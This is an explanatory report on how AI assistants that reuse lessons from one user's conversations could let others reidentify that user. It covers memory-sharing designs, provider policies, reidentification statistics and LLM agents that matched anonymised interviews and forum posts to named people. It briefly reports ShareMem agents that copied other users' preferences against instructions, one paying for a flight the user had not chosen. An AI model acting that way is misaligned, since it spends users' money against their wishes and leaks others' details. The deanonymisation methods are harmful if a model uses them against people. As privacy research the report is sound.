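# Reidentification risk when AI assistants reuse lessons from past users

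## How one user's conversation becomes help for another

An AI assistant answers requests in everyday language, usually using a large language model, a neural network that generates text. Some assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can keep notes on earlier conversations, and researchers have built systems that use notes from one person's conversation to help someone else. The first person is the source user, and the second is the recipient. The assistant helps the recipient by using a lesson, which is any reusable text it derives from a conversation, ranging from a full story to a general rule.

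Many people bring an assistant the same problem, and one of them has often solved it already, so the assistant can help the others by reusing what it learned from that person. But the details that make a lesson worth keeping may also show whose lesson it was. Reidentification means correctly linking a text without names to the person it is about. No known study has counted how often this happens with lessons that a deployed assistant shares, so any estimate has to rely on experiments with memory systems and on attempts to link other kinds of nameless text to people.

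### From conversation to answer

Talking to an assistant almost never changes the underlying model. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, distinguish between what a model learned in training, the text available to it during the current exchange (its context), and what the surrounding application saves for later. When an assistant seems to remember something, the application has added saved notes to the model's context. A lesson from one user therefore usually reaches another as ordinary text, through five steps.

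The application first records the session. When the assistant is an agent that also operates tools such as files, browsers and mail, the record holds far more than the chat. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) logs the user's prompt, every tool call, the results and errors that came back, the user's reactions and the final reply. It logs the intermediate steps because a badly formatted argument or a skipped check can make a task fail without leaving any trace in the final reply. The record can therefore contain things the source user never typed, such as the contents of a file the agent opened.

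A model then turns the record into a lesson, a step called distillation. It may copy the exchange almost whole, summarise it or reduce it to a procedure. The application stores the result, often with a note of who contributed it and who may read it. A shared store is a collection of lessons that the assistant may use to help more than one user.

When a recipient asks for something, the application retrieves stored lessons that resemble the request. It commonly finds them by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings, so a lesson can match without sharing words with the request. In an example from Loomba and Leong, a request for dinner recommendations brings up an old note about a gluten allergy that the request didn't mention.

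Finally, the application adds the retrieved lessons to the model's context alongside the request, and the model writes an answer. The recipient normally sees only that answer. The model may repeat a detail from a lesson, paraphrase it or leave it out. A detail left out of one answer may still appear in the next.

### Channels that cross between users

Consumer assistants mostly use this loop to help the same person whose conversations they remember. Material from those conversations can also reach other people through four channels, which differ in how much of the original conversation they pass on.

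Retrieved examples carry over the most from the original conversation. In *INMS*, Gao and Zhang (2024) proposed Memory Sharing, an early design in which agents write to and read from a common pool. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) describes each entry as a prompt paired with its answer. These pairs need not be abstract, since the prompt may be exactly what someone typed.

A skill library instead holds written procedures, which the agent loads when a task needs them. Shared instructions reach every user's assistant without retrieval, because the operator puts the lesson in the standing prompt. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) includes textual prompts among the things organisations can exchange to improve their agents together when they cannot adjust the model itself.

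The remaining channel is training, in which the provider uses conversations to adjust the model's parameters. This produces no separate lesson that anyone could read or delete. Yang and colleagues point out that readable text can disclose a record word for word, whereas an attacker has to invert a parameter update before learning anything from it. Training therefore exposes data less directly, but Yang and colleagues still count parameter updates among the things that can leak private data.

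### ShareMem, a worked system

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system that implements the whole chain. It is meant for an organisation or platform where every user has a personal copy of the same agent. Each copy keeps a local pool of lessons from its own user's sessions, and all copies can read one shared pool. Personal preferences go into a separate store that only that user's agent can search. The agent may learn from a lesson that temperature matters when it orders a drink, but it has to check the user's own store to find out whether that user wants the drink hot or iced.

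Lessons reach the shared pool in two stages. After a session, a language model acting as local manager reads the record next to as many as five similar lessons from the same user. It can add a lesson, replace one, remove one or do nothing. Any accepted edits go to a shared manager, which sets them against similar entries in the shared pool and makes its own decision. In symbols, let τ be the session, E the user's own lessons, R the shared ones and Δ the accepted edits:

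- local stage: (E, τ) → (E′, Δ)
- shared stage: (R, Δ) → R′

The raw session τ appears only in the first line, so the shared manager works from lessons that a model has already distilled. Hu and colleagues also prompt both managers to replace names, addresses, dates, prices and similar details with blank slots. However, a single session can add an entry, because the procedure doesn't require a lesson to have support from more than one person.

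When retrieving lessons, the system gathers up to 25 candidates each from the local and shared pools, ranks them together and gives the agent no more than five, preferring those from the same website or type of service. The agent can also look up preferences as it works, ten entries at a time, but the system determines which user's store it searches.

The clearest gain came on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. Hu and colleagues divided the benchmark among 20 simulated users and measured step success, which requires the agent to choose both the right element on the page and the right action. Across four language models, ShareMem scored 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points higher than memory confined to one user. With the Qwen model, the score rose from 43.06% to 47.16%.

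This test favoured sharing because, for every website, one user held the past experience and a different user faced the new tasks. When Hu and colleagues assigned the tasks so that recipients nearly always had their own experience of the site, the advantage disappeared (−0.13 points). The agents also received recorded demonstrations with the lessons, so the figures do not show what abstract rules achieve alone. On a benchmark of delivery, shopping and travel requests, the gain in average success was smaller, at 1.25 to 2.46 points.

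A coding benchmark offers some evidence that a useful pool of shared lessons can be small. In three trials with 20 simulated users each, ShareMem ended with 40, 17 and 1 shared lessons. A version that only added entries ended with more than 460 each time and scored worse. If the same held elsewhere, an operator could discard most individual stories with little loss of usefulness, but a result about programming conventions may not apply to something as different as a dispute with an employer.

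Hu and colleagues also tried the opposite policy, letting agents see other users' preferences, labelled by source, and telling them not to copy them. Average scores were lower than ShareMem's on every model, and some agents copied anyway. One booked and paid for a business-class flight, the cabin another user preferred. On the service benchmark, an automated audit confirmed such copying in 235 (3.45%) of the 6,809 failed subtasks in which the agent had seen other people's preferences. The audit looked only at failures and only at copying that broke a requirement, so this figure is not a leakage rate. It does show that a label and an instruction will not reliably keep one person's details out of another person's answer.

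### Other designs

SkillClaw, from Alibaba, shares more freely. The operator uploads sessions from all users, and a central agent groups them by the skill they used, then rewrites existing skills or creates new ones. Overnight, the system tests the old and new versions on tasks from the day's sessions, and by morning every user's agent has the versions that performed better. Users don't take part in this process or see it happen. When Ma and colleagues tested the system with eight simulated users over six days, success on search tasks rose from 22.73% to 34.55%.

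The overnight test measures whether a new skill completes tasks better and more reliably. It doesn't check for private details, and sometimes details make a skill work better. In a smaller trial, success at saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100% once the skill spelled out particulars of the user's environment, such as where to save the file. A file path is usually harmless, but the same pressure to be specific would apply to a lesson about somebody's dismissal, where the details could identify that person.

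*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the consultancy Accenture, uses permissions to control what users share. It divides memory into a private and a shared tier, and every fragment carries a permanent record of its time, its contributor, the agents that produced it and the resources they used. A recipient's agent may read a fragment only if the recipient has access to all of those agents and the agent has access to all of those resources. The system can anonymise or redact a fragment before it enters the shared tier, but the operator has to supply the rules for doing so. The permission check doesn't assess whether a permitted reader could work out whom a fragment describes.

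All three designs either fix in advance who can read the lessons or leave that to access rules. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead assigns an audience to each lesson.

### What the providers state

OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* states that memories belong to the individual account and do not transfer to other users, even within the same workspace. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a memory that Claude builds from the user's own chats, with a separate one for each project. Owners of an organisation's Claude account cannot view or edit a member's individual memories, although administrators can export memory data. Neither company describes a feature that distils a lesson from one customer's chat and retrieves it for another. These help pages describe the design but do not verify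 it, and a failure of access control could expose private memory under any design.

Providers do document training as a path from one person's chat to a system that serves everyone. OpenAI improves ChatGPT by further training it on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). For personal accounts, the training data can include remembered information as well as chats if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces are excluded by default. OpenAI also promises to remove personal identifiers from its training sets "wherever possible".

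Anthropic may train on consumer chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, and on material that users send as feedback or that its systems flag for safety review. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that, where users have given permission, the company detaches the chats from the user's ID and filters or obfuscates sensitive data. Its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that withdrawing permission stops future use of the data but does not remove it from models already trained on it.

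Google's privacy notice for Gemini, quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, ties training to a setting named Keep Activity. Google may use saved chats to train generative models when the setting is on, but when it is off, future chats are not used for training unless the user sends feedback. The activity settings do not govern Google's processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services (Google, 2026). How well anonymisation protects users depends on what Google removes from the chats.

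Training on chats is documented practice at all three companies, subject to their settings and exclusions. Sharing readable lessons between strangers, as in ShareMem, SkillClaw and Collaborative Memory, appears in the published record only as a research design. Ma and colleagues have put their code on GitHub, so an operator who wanted to run such a system could start from that.

### One lesson in four versions

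In this invented example, Daniel Marsh is a veterinary nurse on Norray, a small fictional island. He reported that controlled drugs were missing, lost his job and asked an AI assistant for help. The assistant could later pass on what it learned from him in any of these forms.

| Version | Text of the lesson |
|---|---|
| Full story | Daniel Marsh, a nurse at Norray Vets, checked the controlled-drugs cabinet in March and found eleven vials of ketamine missing. He emailed the owner, Ruth Kerr, that night. Nine days later she dismissed him for lateness. His dated email, next to her letter, won him a settlement. |
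| Story without names | A male veterinary nurse on a small island checked the controlled-drugs cabinet in March and found eleven vials of ketamine missing. He emailed the owner that night. Nine days later she dismissed him for lateness. His dated email, next to her letter, won him a settlement. |
| Generalised story | A worker in animal care reported missing medicines to an employer in writing and lost the job soon afterwards. The dated report helped the worker to contest the employer's reason. |
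| Bare rule | Report a serious problem at work in writing and keep a dated copy. If you then lose your job, compare the dates before you accept the reason your employer gives. |

Every version except the bare rule is an anecdote, a lesson that still describes what happened to a particular person. The full story contains direct identifiers, which are details that name a person or point to them alone. Daniel's name is one, and his phone number would be another if he had given it. The story also names Ruth Kerr, who agreed to nothing and may never have used the assistant.

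Without names, the story still contains quasi-identifiers, which are details that are harmless alone but narrow down who someone is when combined. Suppose Norray has 3,000 residents, including four veterinary nurses, only one of whom is a man. Knowing that the person is a male resident of Norray leaves about 1,500 candidates, but adding his occupation leaves one. Detaching the chat from an account ID doesn't remove these details, because they are in the story itself.

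An observer needs auxiliary information to identify Daniel Marsh from "the only male veterinary nurse on a small island", meaning anything they already know or can look up and match against the lesson. The practice's old staff page would be enough, and so would living on Norray. Similarity search makes it more likely that someone with this information will see the lesson, because the assistant would retrieve it for people with similar questions, such as a colleague asking about gaps in the same drugs cabinet.

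ShareMem's prompts are designed to produce something close to the bare rule. The extraction prompt forbids names, cities, dates, quantities and health values, and requires every value specific to the user to be abstracted. It doesn't list occupation or sex, so their removal would depend on how the model applies the general instruction. Each lesson also needs a line stating when it applies, so that it can be retrieved. A line such as "Applies when a veterinary nurse on a small island loses his job after reporting missing drugs" would work very well for retrieval, but it contains most of what a neighbour would need to identify him.

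## Deciding what counts as a leak and who could recognise the person

Whether that line about the nurse on Norray is a leak depends on what an assessor counts as one and on who reads it. A former colleague would recognise Daniel Marsh, but a recipient in another country would learn only that a nurse had lost his job. An assessor has to settle both points before measuring, or two careful tests of the same shared store could produce very different leak rates.

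### Five outcomes

"Leak" can mean at least five things, and a test should count them separately:

- Exposure: a lesson contains a private fact about a source user, whether or not anyone can tell whose it is.
- Singling out: an observer can tell that a lesson describes one particular person but has no name for them.
- Naming: an observer correctly puts a name to the lesson.
- Inference: an observer learns something new about a person they already know.
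- False match: an observer links the lesson to the wrong person.

Exposure is the easiest to measure, because an assessor can plant invented facts in test conversations and then search the lessons for them. An exposed fact can stay in the shared store without reaching any recipient, so exposure alone is not cross-user leakage. Many exposed facts also don't identify anyone. For example, a user's diabetes is private, but millions of people have diabetes.

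The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats people as identifiable, even without a name, if others can distinguish them from everyone else, because that may be enough to act on. For example, an employer who knew only that "the male veterinary nurse on Norray" had reported his last boss could refuse to hire him without knowing his name. Whether a detail singles someone out depends on the setting. In an example from the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, a year of birth can single someone out within a family but not within a school class.

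An observer has to make several links to identify someone. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* gives the example of an insurer reading a published table of trial results, who would have to know that a particular customer took part, which row was theirs and that the result in that row could reliably be attributed to them. A reader of Daniel's story would likewise have to link him to the assistant, link this lesson to him and trust that nobody had altered the details. Because his story is so distinctive, one good match could be enough to establish all three.

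Inference can happen without any of this matching. The US Institute of Medicine published an example in which every man born in 1967 in a small data set had taken a blood test that doctors often order for a suspected heart attack. Anyone who knows that a man born that year is in the data learns that he had the test, without knowing which record is his. The Institute of Medicine's *Concepts and Methods for De-identifying Clinical Trial Data* (2015) leaves this kind of inference out of its risk measure, partly because all known attacks had tried to identify people. This reason is weaker for an assistant, because someone who receives a lesson may already know the source user and lack only the fact.

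False matches are easy to overlook. In *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, Branson, Good and colleagues (2020) tried to identify patients from an anonymised drug trial report and reported only suspected matches. Only someone with the true identities can check whether a suspected match is correct, so recipients usually can't. If a recipient decided that Daniel's story was about another nurse who had left the practice, that nurse would suffer for it, and a test that counted only correct identifications would not count that harm.

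### Who might recognise the person

A stranger has to rely on public sources. The ICO recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, libraries and public documents, asks around and may get help from an AI chatbot. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes how a broadcaster matched an adverse drug reaction record released by Canada's national drug regulator to an obituary. The broadcaster identified a 26-year-old woman, contacted her family and used her death in a news story.

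Exact wording makes it much easier for a stranger to identify the person. In *Don't quote me*, Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018) searched for tweets quoted in research papers and traced them to the person who wrote them 84% of the time. One journal removed a paper on automatically stripping private information from social networking sites because the paper quoted an HIV-positive patient's post, including dates and infections, according to Retraction Watch's *Family decries publication of child's picture in open access journal*.

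A lesson that no stranger can trace today may also become traceable later, when a newspaper or tribunal publishes more details of the case. *Participant Anonymity in the Internet Age* discusses interviews with relatives of people with severe brain injuries. Some of the families went to court after the researchers had already anonymised and quoted their interviews. One court transcript from such a case gave a patient's age, her job as a hairdresser and the fact that she fell ill the day before a skiing holiday.

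A colleague or relative needs fewer details than a stranger to recognise someone because they start with fewer candidates. If each detail rules out half of the remaining people, as sex roughly does, a stranger looking for one person among 60 million needs about 26 details, while a colleague who suspects that the story is about one of the 200 people they know needs about eight.

Acquaintances also know different things from someone who searches public sources. The Institute of Medicine expects them to know a person's date of birth, approximate education and income, number of children and type of home. *Advancing data science in drug development through an innovative computational framework* adds medical history, key events and dates. A search engine would not reveal that Daniel found eleven vials missing and emailed the owner the same night, but his colleagues might well remember it. An assessor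 who checked the story only against public sources would wrongly class these details as harmless.

*De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* models a "nosey neighbor", such as a coworker, relative or ex-spouse, who doesn't know whether the target is in the data. The neighbour's chance of being right is one divided by the number of people in the whole population who fit the details. Norray has four veterinary nurses, so if a lesson omitted Daniel's sex, a neighbour who knew nothing else would have a one in four chance. If Daniel had mentioned asking an assistant for help, that chance would be much higher.

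Other users may deliberately try to find out what someone told the assistant. If Ruth Kerr wanted to know what her former employee had said about her, she could ask about nurses, ketamine and dismissal in a dozen different ways. If each answer independently had a 30% chance of repeating an identifying detail, the chance of at least one leak in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Testing each question only once would miss most of this risk.

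An operator that keeps the original conversations can look up the source of any lesson. The Institute of Medicine makes the same point about the sponsors of clinical trials. Whether such data can legally be anonymous is a separate question. An assessor will learn more by establishing how many employees can read both the lessons and the conversations, and how likely an outsider is to steal them, than by asking whether the operator could identify someone.

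### What published case reports show

A medical case report describes one patient so that other doctors can learn from the case, much like the anecdotes in a shared store. Editors have long published these reports without names. According to Science Editor, journals often accepted photographs with a black bar across the patient's eyes until the late 1980s, but some stopped when it became clear that the bars did not preserve confidentiality.

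The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) now calls eye masking inadequate. Its *Protection of Research Participants* says authors must leave out identifying details that the report doesn't need and obtain consent if there is any doubt about anonymity. They must also show the manuscript to any identifiable patient before publication. *Best practices for ensuring consent for publishing medical case reports*, from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, says the consent form should make clear to the patient that the journal cannot guarantee anonymity.

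A single detail can be enough to identify someone. In 2017 a journal retracted a report about a child with Gaucher disease, an inherited disorder, because the report named a drug that only one child in the world was taking. Retraction Watch's *Caught Our Notice* (2018) describes how the retraction notice then named the drug and explained that the patient was the only child on it, so the journal had to correct the notice too. An operator could easily make the same mistake when explaining why it had withdrawn a lesson.

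More often, people recognise the whole story. In 2016 the journal *Thorax* published an account of an unnamed man whose fatal lung disease his doctors linked to mould and fungi in his bagpipes. According to Retraction Watch's *Despite apology, bagpipes study not slated for retraction* (2016), his daughter said that anyone who knew him could identify him from the account, and that the family had not known that the bagpipes might have caused his illness. For the family, the leak was an inference, because they learned something new about a person they already knew. The press later published his name, including in IrishCentral's *A warning to Irish bagpipe players*.

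Patients can also recognise themselves. The Embassy of Good Science's *Authors couldn’t find a patient to give consent for case report* describes a 35-year-old woman whose doctors took 11 years to diagnose a mass. She could not be reached for consent, so the report on her case was published with identifying information removed. She read it, recognised herself and asked for its retraction. Source users may recognise themselves in an assistant's answer in the same way, since they know every detail of their own story. This doesn't prove that anyone else would recognise them, but it can destroy their trust in the assistant.

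These cases came to light because something went wrong, so we can't estimate a rate from them. *Public Disclosure on Social Media of Identifiable Patient Information by Health Professionals* (Ahmed, Jagsi and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to providing one. It covers 754 tweets in which health professionals told stories about other people, mostly patients, during a burst of storytelling on Twitter in May 2018. Only 15 tweets (2.0%) named the patient, but the researchers judged that family or friends could probably recognise the situation in 242 (32.1%), so a filter for names would have caught at most 15 of those 242.

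The 32.1% is the coders' estimate. No friend or relative took part, and some of the professionals may have changed details before posting. One researcher coded every tweet and a second independently coded a tenth of them. Their 86.8% agreement shows that they applied the standard similarly, but the standard itself could still be wrong. But a lesson that runs to a paragraph has room for more identifying details than a tweet.

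Reports on COVID-19 patients suggest that authors can cut such details when they try. *Adherence with reporting of ethical standards in COVID-19 human studies* found no patient names in the papers it covered, but the share of case studies that gave age, gender and travel history together fell from 37% in an April search to 4% by November. Greater care may explain some of the fall, though travel history also became less interesting to doctors as the virus spread.

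Changing the facts is another way to protect a patient, but it can mislead readers. COPE's forum of editors advised that authors must declare altered data and composite cases. A Canadian journal, *Paediatrics & Child Health*, published invented cases for years without saying so, then labelled 138 articles as fictional in February 2026. In *‘Deeply troubling’: Pediatric journal’s fictional cases affect more than 2,000 studies*, the Investigative Journalism Bureau counted at least 117 citations of these articles in peer-reviewed publications. One contributor objected that her cases were real. A disguised anecdote would likewise mislead a recipient who took it as evidence of what works.

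### From conversations to identifications

The number of people that recipients recognise depends on a series of steps. In this invented example, an assistant has held 1,000,000 conversations, and each lesson describes a different person.

| Step | Share that passes | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant distils a lesson from the conversation | 10% | 100,000 |
| The lesson keeps an identifying combination of details | 5% | 5,000 |
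| The assistant retrieves the lesson for another user | 20% | 1,000 |
| The assistant repeats the identifying details in its answers | 30% | 300 |

Now suppose that n recipients see each of the 300 stories and that each recipient has a probability p of recognising the person. The expected number of people identified is

300 × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

If p is 1% and there is one showing per person, the expected number of people identified is 3. With 50 showings each, the chance that at least one recipient recognises a given person is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, and the expected number rises to about 118. This is about 39 times as many, rather than 50, because more than one recipient recognises some people.

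To choose p, it helps to split the risk of accidental recognition, as the Institute of Medicine does, into the chance that the reader knows someone in the data and the chance that the reader then identifies that person. The result depends heavily on who the recipients are. If every recipient lives in the source user's town of 20,000, knows 200 of its residents at random and always recognises their stories, p is 200/20,000, or 1%. If recipients instead come at random from a country of 60 million, the same 15,000 showings would produce about 0.05 identifications.

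### What to divide by

The 118 identifications amount to 0.012% of conversations, 0.12% of lessons and 0.79% of the 15,000 answers that contained identifying details. If the lessons came from only 20,000 source users, five from each, and the 118 were all different people, 0.59% of source users were identified.

An operator deciding whether to add one more lesson needs the rate per lesson, but a source user wants to know the risk from everything they have told the assistant. The rate per answer is useful for monitoring, although an operator could lower it just by generating more harmless answers.

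Rates in published studies also depend on which texts are counted. Ahmed and colleagues estimated that patients could recognise themselves in 24.3% of all the tweets they studied, but in 46.6% of those about patients who might still be alive. They also cite an earlier study in which 45 medical blogs contained enough information for patients to identify themselves. That is 17% of the 271 blogs examined, or 39% of the 114 that described individual patients.

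An average can also hide high risks to individuals. In the Institute of Medicine's example, replacing years of birth with decades cut the average probability of identification from 0.59 to 0.33, but at least one person was still certain to be identified. The Institute recommends managing the highest individual risk when anyone can obtain the data, and a store that serves every customer of an assistant comes close to that. The people most at risk are often those who differ from everyone around them. *Anonymising interview data* gives the example of the only known lesbian with breast cancer in a medical practice.

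### What the calculation assumes

The percentages in the table can be multiplied only because each one applies to the lessons that passed the step before. Identifying details probably affect retrieval, because the assistant retrieves lessons by similarity. A retrieval rate measured across all lessons may therefore differ from the rate for the 5,000 identifying ones.

The formula also assumes that every recipient has the same chance of recognising every person, independently of the others. Suppose every recipient would recognise the person in 1% of the stories and no one in the rest. The average chance is still 1%, but showing each story 50 times would identify 3 people, not 118. If one story in ten gave each recipient a 10% chance and the rest gave none, the total would be about 30. Similarity search could raise the total by sending stories to people in the same trade or town as the person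 described. If that raised p to 5% for every story, showing each one 50 times would identify about 277 people.

The estimate also depends on how repetition is modelled. The table assumes that the assistant always repeats the details of 300 lessons and never repeats those of the other 700. If each of the 50 answers per retrieved lesson instead had an independent 30% chance of repeating the lesson's details, the expected number of showings would still be 15,000. But they would be spread over all 1,000 lessons, and recipients would identify about 139 people.

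Filling the chain with published rates from unrelated studies would make it look more realistic, but the total would not be meaningful. Suppose an assessor took the 32.1% of recognisable tweets from Ahmed and colleagues as the share of identifying lessons, and kept the invented 20% for retrieval. For repetition they might use the 3.45% of failed subtasks in which ShareMem confirmed copying, and for recognition the 84% success rate that Ayers and colleagues had when searching for quoted tweets. The chain would then give 186 identifications. But the 32.1% is a judgement about tweets by health professionals, the 3.45% comes only from subtasks that an agent had already failed, and the 84% depends on having a public post word for word. To get a meaningful total, an assessor has to follow one set of lessons from one system through every step.

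## How often text without names has been traced to a person

Many studies have measured how often someone holding a text without names can find the person it describes, with results ranging from a few per cent to 99%. The attacker's skill explains part of that spread, but much of it comes from how the researchers chose the people and what they gave the attacker to compare. None of the studies tried to identify people from lessons in a shared store.

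### Why a few details are enough

Suppose Daniel's country has 60 million people, of whom 20,000 are veterinary nurses. If 0.2% of those nurses live on islands, 40 people remain. If 5% of the 40 are men, two remain. If just one of them lost his job over missing drugs, the story fits only Daniel.

A stranger would need 26 details to identify Daniel if each ruled out only half of the remaining people. His occupation narrows the search as much as 11 or 12 such details, because only one person in 3,000 shares it. The island counts as about nine more. His sex would normally count as one, but it counts as four because so few veterinary nurses are men.

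As in the chain from conversations to identifications, each percentage must describe the people who still match after the earlier details. Half of the population is male, so an assessor who used 50% instead of 5% would expect 20 men among the island nurses rather than two. The 0.2% for nurses would also be wrong if it came from the general population, since an island full of livestock may need more veterinary nurses per head than a city does. "Works with animals" narrows the search a good deal on its own, but adds nothing after "veterinary nurse".

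In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) concludes that an assessor has to count combinations of details in the whole population, because the frequency of each detail alone doesn't predict how rare the combination is. In her table of twelve patients, half are white and five are women, so multiplication predicts two or three white women, but there is only one. She also describes an Illinois postcode that consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65, so being 40 years old would be a rare detail there.

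### What census tables and film ratings showed

Sweeney used the 1990 US census to estimate that 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million, had a unique combination of sex, full date of birth and five-digit ZIP code. The estimate fell to 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and to 18% with the county.

Sweeney's 87% figure is still widely quoted but probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle couldn't fully explain the difference because he didn't have enough detail about Sweeney's methods, but he suspected that the 1990 tables gave ages by ZIP code only in broad bands. He published his method so that others could check it, which makes 63% the safer figure.

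Golle also found that using only the year of birth instead of the full date cut the share of people with a unique combination of sex, ZIP code and birth information from 63.3% to 0.2%. The typical person under 50 then belonged to a group of about 200 people with the same sex, ZIP code and birth year. For someone editing a lesson, the precision of a detail can therefore matter more than whether it is included.

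A unique combination of details must still be matched to a name. According to the digital rights group EFF, Sweeney identified the medical record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by searching a voter list for the city of Cambridge that she had bought for $20. The list gave each voter's name beside the same three details.

She later tested the method on volunteers who had shared their DNA data with the Personal Genome Project. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), about 579 of them had given all three details, and Sweeney named 241, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. Public records don't list everyone, which is one likely reason her rate was lower than Golle's 63%.

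An observer who finds a match may still have the wrong person, because someone else could fit the same details. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculated how likely a match is to be right. If a share p of a population of n people has some combination of details, the chance is

κ = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / (np).

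When several people fit a record, the chance of picking the right one is one divided by the number who fit. The formula averages that chance over how many lookalikes the person might have. Rocher and colleagues estimated p with a model that accounts for which attributes tend to occur together, so they did not have to assume that the attributes were independent. They estimated that Sweeney's match for Weld had a 77% chance of being right. If the medical record had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

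An assessor who had counted exactly two male nurses on the islands would give a match to Daniel a 50% chance of being right. If two is only an average calculated from the shares, there might be no lookalikes or four, and the formula gives 43%. If one in a hundred such men loses his job over missing drugs, the expected number falls to 0.02, and a match would be right 99% of the time. The shared store covers only some people's stories, but this makes little difference, because a reader who finds Daniel has very probably found the right man if hardly anyone else in the country fits the details.

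Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. This figure comes from a statistical model of census records, and nobody tried to name those people.

Details other than demographics can also identify someone. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, studied the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, which Netflix had published without names for a contest. An attacker who knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings could usually find that person's record or narrow the search to a few, even if the dates were off by two weeks and some of the ratings were wrong. The researchers used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to find the records of known users, which contained signs of their political views.

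The attack works because hardly any two people rate the same set of films. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore refused to divide data in advance into quasi-identifiers and everything else, since any fact can help identify someone if an observer knows it. A detail such as "eleven vials" could do the same, though no standard checklist of personal data would include it.

### Four attacks on one set of interviews

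Language models that can search the web match free text to a person in minutes, a task that used to take an investigator hours. Interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, after redacting some identifying details, show how well the models do this. In the 1,250 interviews, an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs.

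*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported the first matches about five weeks later. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) and *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reported further attempts to identify the scientists. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined the whole release.

| Study | Interviews attacked | Matches | Share |
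|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned specific published work | 6 | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists | 6 | None claimed |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 participants | 43 | 3.4% |

The first two rates look high because the researchers excluded interviews that contained little usable information. Out of all 125 scientists, Li matched six (4.8%) and Lermen and colleagues matched nine (7.2%). An operator estimating the risk from a whole shared store needs full-sample rates like these, provided the store also contains many lessons with nothing distinctive in them.

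Li had a model search for publications that fitted each interview and rate its confidence in each match. It rated seven matches "very high". Li compared the interviews with the publications and accepted six. In the seventh case, the project seemed to be still under review. The model had found earlier papers by much the same team, and Li expects that publishing the project would make the person identifiable. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

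A match to a paper doesn't always identify the participant, because the paper may have several authors. Some of Li's matches were theses, which have only one author. Li reported the findings to Anthropic, which replied that participants had consented to having their raw transcripts released and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

The agent that Lermen and colleagues used named 11 scientists and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers rejected two of the 11 because the transcript contradicted the named person's academic profile. Ko and colleagues found one participant partly through wording, as with the quoted tweets, because the interviewee had described a philosophy of research in nearly the same words as a public profile.

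Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of who gave these interviews, so the matches rest on the researchers' judgement. On Wen and Li's first pass, their model gave a confident answer for 124 interviews, but in 60 of those it had found only Anthropic's dataset online, and in three it had found a business. To make their matches more reliable, they repeated the search up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. This removes lucky guesses, but a mistake the model made three times would still pass, and a participant it found only twice would be dropped, so the true number could be higher or lower than 43.

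### Forum accounts with known owners

Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check each identification. A model summarised what each user had posted and removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and an agent then tried to work out who the person was. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly.

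It did less well on Reddit, where it identified 13 of 25 users of academic forums and got five wrong. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice in software, it identified nine and got one wrong. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many of the career posts were too generic, because they never mentioned an employer, project or qualification that would set the writer apart. They also caution that people who publish their LinkedIn address may reveal more in general than people who want to stay anonymous.

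These agents searched the open web, but in a larger experiment the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When 99% of its answers were right (its precision), the method found 45.1% of the accounts (its recall). At the same precision, a version of the Netflix attack adapted to this data found 0.1%.

A bigger crowd gave surprisingly little protection. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55.2% with 89,000.

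All 987 people did have an account in the pool, however, and an attacker working through a shared store wouldn't have that assurance. Let π be the share of texts whose subject is among the attacker's candidates. Let T be how often the attacker names such a subject correctly, F how often the attacker names someone else instead, and G how often the attacker names anybody when the real subject isn't there. Then

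precision = πT / [πT + πF + (1 − π)G].

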